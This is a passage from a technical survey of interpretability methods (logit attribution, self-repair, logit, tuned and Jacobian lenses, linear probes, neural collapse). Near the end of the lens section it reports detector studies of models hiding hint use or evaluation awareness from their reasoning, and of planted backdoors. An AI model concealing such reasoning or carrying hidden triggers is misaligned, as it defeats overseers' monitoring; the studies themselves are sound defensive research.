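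They ran all three models on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For every attention head, they compared the fixed-scale contribution to the correct next token's logit with the change measured by subtracting the head's output from the final state and normalizing again. In the original model, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the measured change, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In the control it was 58% (39% to 75%), so fine-tuning alone did not reduce the error. In the model without LayerNorm it was zero, because the two quantities are equal when the divisor is constant.

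An error of about half is too large to ignore, but it is an average over all heads, including many that barely affect a given token, and it applies to single logits. The error for a large contribution to a logit difference could be quite different.

Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. On 480 indirect-object prompts, the average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the method's errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident, and their loss on filtered test text was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model.

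Part of the overconfidence may come from losing components that work like q. GPT-2 medium has "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward block, which write large vectors but change all the logits by about the same amount. Their contribution to any logit difference is therefore close to zero at a fixed scale. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the original model's loss increased, but the loss of the version without LayerNorm did not change. The neurons had been adjusting the original model's confidence through the scale, an effect that direct logit attribution cannot detect.

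### Direct and total effects

Even with the scale corrected, a contribution covers only one of the ways a component can affect the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard distinction in causal analysis between direct and total effects. The direct effect of changing a component's output is the change in the logits when all other components' outputs stay the same. The total effect is the change when later components recompute their outputs from the altered state. If the normalization scale also stays fixed, the direct effect of deleting a component is exactly minus its contribution.

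Only components that write at the readout position can have a direct effect. Output written at an earlier token can act only through a later attention head. In the indirect-object task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 matter mainly because they turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues tested this in a reduced version of GPT-2 small, which kept 26 heads active and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. Removing the four heads cut the average logit difference from 2.62 to 0.24.

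A small direct contribution is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. The feed-forward blocks contribute almost nothing directly in TransformerLens's attribution, but when Wang and colleagues removed all of them except the first, the average logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name.

### When later components compensate

Deleting a component often changes the logit difference by less than the component's direct contribution, even though the deletion may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had begun to copy the right name, and head 10.7 had switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. This compensation is called self-repair.

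Copy suppression explains part of this compensation. If the name movers no longer predict the name, heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress, and their negative contributions shrink. McDougall and colleagues found that these two heads supplied 39% of the compensation from later heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, and more to it when the name movers are removed.

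The two negative heads also compensate for each other. In the 26-head version, removing 11.10 raised the average logit difference by 0.51, from 2.62 to 3.13. With 10.7 already gone, removing 11.10 raised it by 0.80, from 3.27 to 4.07. A head's total effect therefore depends on which other components are still working.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this behaviour came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They took 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from attention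 layers that increased their contributions, and the rest from feed-forward blocks that normally reduce the logit of the leading token but reduced it less after the intervention.

Because of this second mechanism, a component's direct contribution can differ from the effect of deleting it. Suppose one component adds 1 logit to an answer, and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7. The component's direct contribution is 1, but deleting it also stops the subtraction, so the answer loses only 0.3.

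Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested for compensation in several model families by removing single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large contributions, the contribution hardly predicted the effect of removing the head.

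Normalization causes some of this even when no later component responds. A head's output often points partly the same way as the rest of the state, so removing it makes the state shorter. The final normalization then uses a smaller divisor, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduced the divisor on 91% of those tokens, and replacing it with zeros reduced the divisor on all of them.

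Across models, they estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Their summary instead describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different ratio. The estimate depends on limiting each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They recommend treating the estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters, not a precise share.

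The remainder involves attention heads and feed-forward neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last feed-forward block compensated for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases tested. These neurons mostly differ from prompt to prompt, so no fixed repair unit can be switched off.

Self-repair makes removal experiments harder to interpret, but the important components still tend to stand out, because compensation is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. The results also depend on what replaces the removed component's output. Rushing and Nanda advise against zeros, which disturb the scale most, and suggest holding the normalization factor fixed during the experiment.

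### An exact sum is not a causal explanation

With the scale fixed, the contributions add up to the logit difference m however the state is split, even arbitrarily. The matching total confirms the arithmetic, and the individual contributions show which components wrote along the readout direction. They do not show that the prompt caused a component to write what it did, or that its output remained in the final state.

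*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in the first layer of a four-layer language model that has a large contribution but almost no influence. Six heads in the third layer read its output and write roughly the opposite, which removes about 91% of it. On sampled text, this cancelled an average of 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens. The total is still correct because the opposite contributions appear under the six later heads, but the first head's entry is misleading on its own.

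They then wrote prompts that exploit this, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model correctly gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top", and the attribution assigns a substantial share of that difference to the first-layer head. In 300 random trials, replacing the head's input with unrelated text left its contribution almost unchanged. The head raises the logit of "bottom" relative to "top" whatever the prompt is about, so it cannot explain why "bottom" scores higher for this prompt. The other large head contributions changed sharply in the same test.

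This example covers one head in one small model, but the test takes little compute and works on any component. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing contributions across prompts with different correct answers, and replacing activations to measure effects that pass through later layers.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) combines attribution with an intervention in a model that fills in Sudoku grids. Attribution suggested that one head lowers the logits of digits already present in a column, but only for columns 4 to 6. Replacing the head's output with its average gave a suppression gap of 1.43 logits for those columns and −0.17 for the controls. This result supports the attribution, and the control value makes a general effect on all digits an unlikely explanation.

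## Reading the decision at earlier layers

Direct logit attribution splits the final hidden state into parts. A lens instead converts the hidden state at an earlier layer directly into token scores, so a researcher can track how "yes" compares with "no" from layer to layer. To do this, the lens replaces the remaining layers with a simple function.

### Three stand-ins for the skipped layers

Let h now be the residual stream at some earlier layer, x the state after the last layer, and r′ the readout direction with the normalization gains included. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, simply leaves the skipped layers out. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding W_U directly to h:

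logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

For two answers this gives

m_logit = r′·h / s(h)

plus the same output constants as at the last layer. The yes-minus-no direction is r′ at every layer. Before division by the scale, r′·h is a running total of the components' direct contributions, and it shares their weakness: output that later layers will erase counts in full until they erase it.

The logit lens works if a direction means the same thing at every layer, but this isn't guaranteed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding, while earlier layers can store a concept along whatever direction is useful for the next computation. They cite Belrose and colleagues (2023), who found that the logit lens was unreliable in early layers and failed entirely on the models BLOOM and OPT.

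Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It has a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer, and training adjusts them until the resulting token probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

m_tuned = ((Aᵀr′)·h + r′·b) / s(Ah + b)

The yes-minus-no direction is now Aᵀr′, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. This direction differs from layer to layer. The term r′·b shifts the numerator by the same amount for every prompt.

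The Jacobian lens uses derivatives instead of a fit. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian of x with respect to h. It varies from prompt to prompt, so they average it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, over the position t of the hidden state, and over the positions t′ where the change arrives:

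J = average of ∂x_t′ / ∂h_t over passages, t, and t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

m_J = (Jᵀr′)·h / s(Jh)

Setting J to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. (The released code sums over t′ instead of averaging, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues, and skips the first 16 positions because their statistics are unusual. For passages of equal length, the sum differs from an average over all pairs only by an overall factor, which the normalization removes.)

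The average includes later positions because attention carries the influence of h forward. Jᵀr′ therefore reflects a tendency to say "yes" rather than "no" at some point from here on, not specifically in the next token. A version limited to t′ = t is closer to what m means. Gurnee and colleagues tried this and other versions and found that their results changed little.

Jᵀr′ also differs from the average gradient of the logit difference. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that the derivative of the final normalization depends on the context, so averaging Jacobians of the state differs from averaging derivatives of the logits. For a single pair of answers, either average takes little compute. Computing the full matrix J takes one backward pass per passage for every entry of the final state, but backpropagating r′ gives Jᵀr′ with only one backward pass per passage.

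The three lenses can disagree about the same state. With r′ = (0.8, −0.4) as before and an earlier state h = (1, 3), the logit lens gives r′·h = −0.4, a "no". If J has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), then Jh = (2.5, 1.5) and r′·Jh = 1.4, a "yes". A tuned lens with A equal to the identity and b = (1, 0) gives −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4, also a "yes", but only because b adds 0.8 for every prompt. Dividing by the scale doesn't change any of these signs.

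### Why an average slope can differ from the best fit

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both reduce the skipped layers to one matrix, and one might expect roughly the same matrix from each. The comparison is easiest with a simplified tuned lens that minimizes the squared error in x, rather than the mismatch in token probabilities. Writing E for an average over hidden states, it minimizes

E‖x − (Wh + b)‖²

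and the solution is

W* = Cov(x, h) Cov(h)⁻¹
b* = E[x] − W* E[h]

In one dimension W* is the ordinary regression slope, the covariance divided by the variance.

Suppose h is a single number and the later layers compute f(h) = tanh(10h), which rises sharply from about −1 to about +1 as h passes zero. On half the prompts h is very close to −1, and on the other half it is very close to +1. A regression line fitted to these points has a slope of about 1 and predicts the output almost perfectly. The average derivative of f is practically zero, however, because f is nearly flat at both clusters. If h instead follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the regression slope and the average derivative are both about 0.8. Nearly all of that average derivative comes from states near zero, where the derivative reaches 10.

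That agreement is no accident. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive it for the Jacobian lens from a 1981 result by the statistician Charles Stein. Let p be the probability density of h. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh = −E[f(h) · p′(h)/p(h)]

The boundary term disappears as long as f(h)p(h) goes to zero for very large and very small h. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², p′(h)/p(h) equals −(h − μ)/σ². Substituting gives

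E[f′(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)] / σ² = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)

which is the regression slope. The same steps work for every pair of input and output entries of a vector, so for Gaussian hidden states the average Jacobian equals W*, however nonlinear f is.

Real hidden states are not Gaussian, and Yan and colleagues separate the resulting error into two parts. One is the error that remains even with the best possible matrix, because no flat map can follow a curved function:

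curvature error = E‖f(h) − E[f(h)] − W*(h − μ)‖²

The other comes from using the wrong slope. Write p′/p as its Gaussian value plus a remainder g(h), which in many dimensions is a vector. The gap between the two slopes is then

D = W* − E[J_f(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) g(h)ᵀ]

where J_f is the Jacobian of f. D is zero if the states are Gaussian, and also if f is linear. In the switch example with two clusters, the curvature error is zero and D is 1. The invented network in which later layers compute 2ab has the opposite problem. Its slope in a is 2b, which averages to zero if b is equally often 1 and −1, and the regression slope is zero as well. The whole error is then curvature, and neither lens can read that decision.

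With the right constant added, the expected squared error of the average-derivative map is the curvature error plus the trace of D Cov(h) Dᵀ (the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries). Yan and colleagues instead add the squared entries of D without the covariance, which is exact only if the hidden states have uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance. Their total may therefore misstate how much each part contributes. But in Qwen3-8B both parts shrink as the source layer gets closer to the output, as expected, because fewer layers remain to add curvature. At the last layer, x equals h, so both errors are zero.

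Even for Gaussian states, the Jacobian lens leaves out the constant b* = E[x] − Jμ. It computes Jh, while the best fit is Jh + b*, so the numerator of every yes-minus-no reading is off by a fixed amount. The logit lens has no constant term either.

Stein's identity also requires x to be a function of h alone, but x depends on hidden states at other tokens too. The derivative and the regression slope can therefore differ even when x is linear and the hidden states are Gaussian. For example, suppose x = 2h + 3c, where c comes from another token, and h and c are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, with correlation 0.5. The derivative of x with respect to h is 2 everywhere, but the slope from regressing x on h is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, because h partly predicts c.

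A regression tends to predict the decision before the network has computed it, partly because it estimates the final state that usually follows a hidden state like h. That estimate includes whatever later layers will compute from h or bring in from other tokens. A derivative measures the response to a change in h too small to set off much further processing, so it stays closer to what h already contains. This argument is plausible but doesn't always hold. For Gaussian states and a fixed function of h, the regression slope and the average derivative are equal, so any advantage of the derivative has to come from non-Gaussian states or from other tokens. The derivative can also do worse on a binary decision. In the switch example, h completely determines the answer, but the average derivative misses it while the regression gets it right.

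### Hidden steps and final answers

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. To give the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, for example, it first has to find "Mars". A lens scored well if it ranked the hidden concept near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets, slightly ahead of the logit lens on chains of facts and word associations, and well ahead on the other four. The tuned lens trailed both. On the planet prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" further down the list at best.

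When the task is to predict the model's output, the ranking is roughly reversed. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern on Qwen3-8B, where the Jacobian lens's top token matched the next token in the text continuously for only the last 0.94 layers before the output, on average. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength because they want to see intermediate steps. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise distinguishes the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the Jacobian lens, which describes how the current state influences outputs. The tuned lens, or a probe trained on the answer, is therefore the better choice when the only goal is to forecast a yes-or-no answer early.

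An early forecast from the tuned lens needs checking because it may come from b rather than from h. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, A is nearly the identity matrix, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes entirely from b. For a binary decision, b adds the same constant, r′·b, to the numerator on every prompt. If the model usually answers "yes", this constant alone can make the tuned lens look accurate at layers where h has contributed nothing to the choice.

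### Swapping what the lens finds

A lens can rank the right concept highly without having found a direction that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping pairs of concepts inside the network. Each token has a lens vector, its row of the matrix W_U J. For two tokens with vectors v_1 and v_2, they find the coefficients c_1 and c_2 with which these vectors best reproduce h, exchange the coefficients, leave the rest of h alone, and let the model continue. Written out, the new state is

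h + (c_2 − c_1)(v_1 − v_2)

If the tokens are "yes" and "no", v_1 − v_2 is the yes-minus-no direction, apart from the gains. The swap is then a form of steering in which the hidden state determines the size of the change.

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, and swapping "spider" for "ant" there changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap made the matching new answer the most probable token in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the first swap worked only because the "spider" vector contained a bit of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

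In another test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for various facts about them. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts whose lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap.

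They also tested whether other directions worked as well. For 90 two-step prompts, they built a vector for the hidden concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a combination of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. Vectors from the logit lens and tuned lens also had weaker effects. On the two-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the hidden concept disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

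Two of the swap experiments involve binary answers. In one, the prompt lists a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, followed by a statement that the last outcome made the model happy or sad and an instruction to consider repeating or switching. At the end of the prompt, the lens shows words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the corresponding vectors between the two versions changed the choice from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. Because these vectors encoded the strategy rather than the letters, the result is good evidence that the model's choice depended on that intermediate step.

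The other experiment shows that a concept can appear in the lens and be relevant to the question without the decision depending on that copy of it. The model is asked whether a Spanish passage containing a French sentence switches languages. "Spanish" appears in the lens, but swapping it for "French" leaves the answer at "Yes". The same swap does change the answer when the model has to name the passage's language or one of its famous authors. Across eight passages, the language name appeared in the lens about equally often whether or not the swap affected the answer.

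### A small-model replication and two detector tests

The Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens in an independent replication on GPT-2 small and medium. On 60 held-out prompts, it gave the model's own next token a worse median rank at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 layers in the medium model, with a near-tie at the remaining layer. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 did not help.

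Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens weakest at next-token prediction, so this part of the result agrees with theirs. A test on tokens further ahead is more damaging, because it should suit a lens that averages over later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave the tokens one to five places ahead log probabilities 8 to 9 lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 medium, the deficit grew from about 5 at the nearest token to about 7 at the furthest. However, the replication did not test for hidden intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The main claim for the Jacobian lens remains untested on these models, but these results give no reason to trust it there.

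The replication also found that rank scores can be misleading because GPT-2's output constants favour common words. A token's constant has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of its frequency. With the constants removed, the logit lens's median rank at the earliest layer worsened from 43 to 910, so much of its apparent success there came from favouring common words. The Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer. In a yes-minus-no reading, the same constants favour whichever answer word is more common.

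Using a lens as a detector is harder still. In one test, a Jacobian lens was used to detect when Qwen2.5-7B followed hints in its prompts without saying so. It scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that used only weighted word counts from the transcript. The gain was smaller than the margin fixed in advance, so the test did not show that the lens was more useful than reading the text. The lens scored 0.591 on control prompts without hints, which suggests that it mostly did not flag concealment where there was none.

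*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner binary test. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognized that it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then used the lens to predict the sign from earlier hidden states. One score was the log probability of evaluation-related words minus that of deployment-related words, averaged over the middle layers. This resembles a yes-minus-no difference between two token sets.

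Donnelly and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best of 22 lens scores, at the best of 11 positions, had a median AUC of 0.717 over four benchmarks. Its AUC was 0.821 on ordinary user conversations and 0.516 on the hardest benchmark, where the confidence interval included 0.5. Picking the best of so many combinations inflates the result, although the best trained probe reached only 0.661 at the same position. They conclude that neither method is reliable for this purpose. They fitted the lens on the original model and applied it to the fine-tuned one, which may have reduced its accuracy.

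### Improving the average

Some of the Jacobian lens's weaknesses come from how it averages. Yan and colleagues measured the energy (squared size) of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small minority of pairs holds most of the total. They then built the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the highest-energy pairs. Their score counts the layers and positions at which a hidden concept ranks in the top ten. Averaged over six tasks, it was 18.71 with all pairs, 22.14 with the top 20%, 22.00 with the top 10%, and 16.45 with the top 1%. Using the top 20% raised the score for multilingual prompts from 40.07 to 48.40 but slightly lowered it for two-step facts, from 16.58 to 16.35.

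Noise also builds up during the backward pass. *R-lens* leaves the forward computation unchanged but simplifies the derivatives, for instance by treating the normalization divisor as a constant. For a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the modified lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, on the word "sushi", while the ordinary Jacobian lens does not show it until layer 14. At least some of the meaningless readings in early layers therefore come from the lens, not from a lack of content. The improvement grew with model size, and the smallest models showed none.

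The J++ lens combines both ideas. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described it in October as a preliminary result. They sort the hidden states at each layer into clusters, average the simplified derivatives separately within each cluster, and add up the resulting matrices with learned weights:

J⁺⁺ = w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 + … + w_n J_n

In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so the yes-minus-no direction is J⁺⁺ᵀr′. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that this lens finds hidden intermediate concepts more reliably than the other Jacobian lenses, but they give no figures in their short update.

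In an independent test on a different task, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on) in Qwen3.5-4B, extracted the main directions in which the weights had changed, and decoded them into tokens. With the J++ lens, a word naming the backdoor was among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12. The results were mixed for differences between hidden states, which are more relevant here.

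According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the J⁺⁺ lens has eight clusters per layer, whose weights are trained on tasks with known intermediate steps. J⁺⁺ gives better readings, but because its weights are trained and some can be negative, it is no longer an average derivative, and Stein's identity does not apply to it as it stands. It is partly a trained readout, though it is trained on tasks other than the decision under study.

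### Interpreting a yes-minus-no reading

Suppose the Jacobian lens's yes-minus-no score turns positive at layer 20 of a 32-layer model and stays positive. Then the hidden state from layer 20 on has a positive component along Jᵀr′, a direction that pushes the model towards "yes" and away from "no" on average over ordinary text. This does not show that the model decided at layer 20, because the information may have been present earlier in a form that the lens could not read, as with "Japan", and later layers could still have reversed the decision.

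The lens leaves out or adds constants that can shift the score, so the zero point needs its own calibration. One remedy is to run the lens on prompts whose correct answers are half "yes" and half "no", and check whether some threshold, not necessarily zero, separates the two groups' scores. Asking about both a statement and its negation, as *Beyond Calibration* did, also reveals a general preference for "yes" or "no".

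Lens readings also need controls, because a lens always returns some ranking of the vocabulary. *Silent Dissent* (2026) counts how often a concept appears in the top 100 tokens and subtracts the rate for an unrelated control concept, averaging over a range of layers chosen in advance. A binary reading can use control pairs in the same way. If "up" minus "down" separates the prompts as well as "yes" minus "no" does, the lens reading reflects something other than the answer. *Silent Dissent* also refits the lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, because the available lens was fitted to the base model.

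An intervention can test whether the decision depends on the component that the lens found. One direct test is to swap the "yes" and "no" coordinates at layer 20 and rerun the model. If the answer flips, a push along this direction can control the output. The same push at a layer close to the output would nearly always flip the answer, because the direction there is almost r′ itself, so it is more informative to compare the effect across layers. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may hold another copy of the decision outside the two lens vectors, or J may be a poor approximation for this particular prompt, whose own derivative can differ from the average in size and even in sign.

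## Training a linear probe for a decision

A lens turns hidden states into word scores without any labelled examples of the decision. Linear probes start from such examples. Given hidden states from prompts that a model refused (label 1) and prompts that it answered (label 0), a probe is a weight vector w and a constant b for which the score

s = w·h + b

tends to be positive in the first group and negative in the second. This has the same form as the logit difference at the last layer, but w comes from the labels and not from the network's own weights. The network may compute nothing resembling s.

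### The procedure

1. Choose what the label describes. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, distinguishes a choice that the model is about to make, such as refusing, from the correctness of its answer. A late hidden state has to encode the choice, because the model acts on it, but nothing forces a model to encode whether its answer is true.
2. Record the hidden state at the same position in every prompt, usually the last token, and at every layer of interest.
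3. Split by group, so that all prompts on one topic or from one template fall on the same side. Otherwise the probe can do well on the test set by recognizing a phrase from training.
4. Fit the probe on the training groups only, including any rescaling of the states.
5. Choose the layer and other settings on separate validation data, because the best of thirty layers looks good partly by luck.
6. Test on the held-out groups, then on data from another source.
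7. Run control tasks and text-only baselines.

The strict split matters because a probe with enough dimensions can fit even random labels. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labels on d + 1 points unless the points lie in a special arrangement. One of Kazei's comparisons had 549 examples in 2,048 dimensions, so Kazei reduced each state to the 16 directions of greatest variation before fitting. Using between 4 and 64 directions changed the best accuracies by at most about five percentage points.

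### Three ways to fit the direction

Let μ_1 and μ_0 be the average hidden states of the two classes. The simplest probe, the difference of class means, points from one average to the other and puts the boundary halfway between them:

w = μ_1 − μ_0
b = −w·(μ_1 + μ_0)/2

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also accounts for how states vary within a class. Let V be the within-class covariance matrix, which LDA assumes to be the same for both classes, and let π_1 and π_0 be the two classes' shares of the examples. Then

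w = V⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_0)
b = −w·(μ_1 + μ_0)/2 + log(π_1/π_0)

Multiplying by V⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which states vary a lot within each class.

Logistic regression skips the means and covariances. It treats σ(s) as the probability of label 1 and chooses w and b to minimize

−Σ_i [y_i log σ(s_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(s_i))] + λ‖w‖²

where y_i is the label of example i. The last term penalizes long weight vectors. Without it, w grows without limit on perfectly separable data, because scaling up a classifier that makes no errors always lowers the loss.

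These methods can give very different directions. Suppose the states have two independent coordinates, with variances of 4 and 0.25 in both classes, and the class means differ by (2, 1). The mean difference points mostly along the noisier first coordinate. LDA divides each difference by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). This direction points mostly along the second coordinate, 56 degrees from the mean difference. If the coordinates are Gaussian and the classes equally common, the mean difference classifies 73% of examples correctly and LDA classifies 87% correctly.

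### When a linear rule is optimal

No classifier of any kind could beat LDA in that example. The best possible rule picks the label that is more probable given h, so it compares the two classes' log densities. For a Gaussian class with mean μ and covariance V, the log density is a constant minus ½(h − μ)ᵀV⁻¹(h − μ). The quadratic term hᵀV⁻¹h is the same for both classes and cancels in the difference, which leaves

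log p_1(h) − log p_0(h) = (μ_1 − μ_0)ᵀV⁻¹h − ½(μ_1ᵀV⁻¹μ_1 − μ_0ᵀV⁻¹μ_0)

If the hidden states h in each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, adding the log prior ratio log(π_1/π_0) to the log likelihood ratio gives LDA's score s. The probability of label 1 is then σ(s), so with enough data logistic regression finds the same boundary. Logistic regression also works for some non-Gaussian classes, because it only requires the log odds to be linear in h.

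If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. In the extreme case, both classes have mean zero and differ only in their variance, v_1 or v_0 in every direction. The log-likelihood ratio is then

log p_1(h) − log p_0(h) = (d/2) log(v_0/v_1) + ½(1/v_0 − 1/v_1)‖h‖²

and the boundary is a sphere. The mean difference is zero, so it gives no direction at all. In one dimension, with v_0 = 1 and v_1 = 4, the best rule chooses label 1 when |h| exceeds 1.36 and is right 66% of the time, while the best single threshold is right 58% of the time.

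Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on a linear and a quadratic classification task. Each prompt held labelled points from two Gaussian classes and one unlabelled point to classify. The classes changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to infer the rule from the labelled points. In the linear task, the classes had equal covariance and means of k + μ and k − μ. In the quadratic task, both means were zero and the variances differed.

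On the quadratic task, the transformer was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for an ideal classifier that knows the true variances. Its logits had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true log-likelihood ratio. On the linear task, it was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the ideal classifier. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, because the model has to estimate two vectors, μ and k, from a limited number of examples, whereas the quadratic task requires only two variances. But the learned rule was also approximate, since the correlation between the logits and the true ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57 when the shifts k were much larger than in training.

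The final readout is linear, so in the quadratic task the network has to compute something like ‖x‖² before the readout. In the linear task, some first-layer attention heads already wrote strongly along the final decision direction (cosine above 0.7). In the quadratic task, no first-layer head had a cosine above 0.26, and the logit lens showed almost no trace of the answer before the final layer. These are correlations in tiny models, but they illustrate why a linear probe can fail at an early layer even when the network solves the task.

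### Neural collapse

The mean difference can also match the network's own readout direction if training arranges the classes symmetrically. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found such an arrangement in image classifiers that they kept training long after the error on the training images had reached roughly zero. They named it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

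- The last hidden states of each class converge to their class mean.
- Measured from the overall mean μ_G, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them. With C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1).
- Each class's weight vector in the final layer lines up with its class mean, w_c = γ(μ_c − μ_G), with the same γ for every class.
- The classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest.

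Subtracting the weight vectors of two classes gives

r = w_1 − w_0 = γ(μ_1 − μ_0)

so the readout direction is the mean difference, apart from its length. The variation that LDA corrects for has disappeared.

Papyan and colleagues observed this trend in three families of networks on seven datasets, each with equal numbers of images per class. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) derives the alignment mathematically for two classes, but only for shallow networks and a restricted kind of data. Ordinary training may not reach full collapse. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), a network whose training penalizes only the classifier's weights can instead keep lowering its loss by shrinking those weights and enlarging the hidden states. Collapse on training images also doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding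 Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) showed for a standard image classifier.

Language models violate the usual conditions for neural collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained models with at most 1,024 hidden dimensions on simple stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. That is too few dimensions for all the class means to be at equal angles to each other. Some tokens are far more common than others, and training lasts only a few epochs. The same context can also have several continuations. For example, a comma follows "Once upon a time" only about three quarters of the time. Larger models and longer training brought some parts of neural collapse closer, but did not improve the alignment between class means and weight vectors. The match between the mean difference and r therefore needs checking in a language model.

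### Refusals and confident errors

In Kazei's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of 784 factual questions and answered 402 incorrectly. At the last layer, the difference between the mean hidden states for refusals and wrong answers had a cosine of 0.46 with the logistic regression direction, an angle of 63 degrees.

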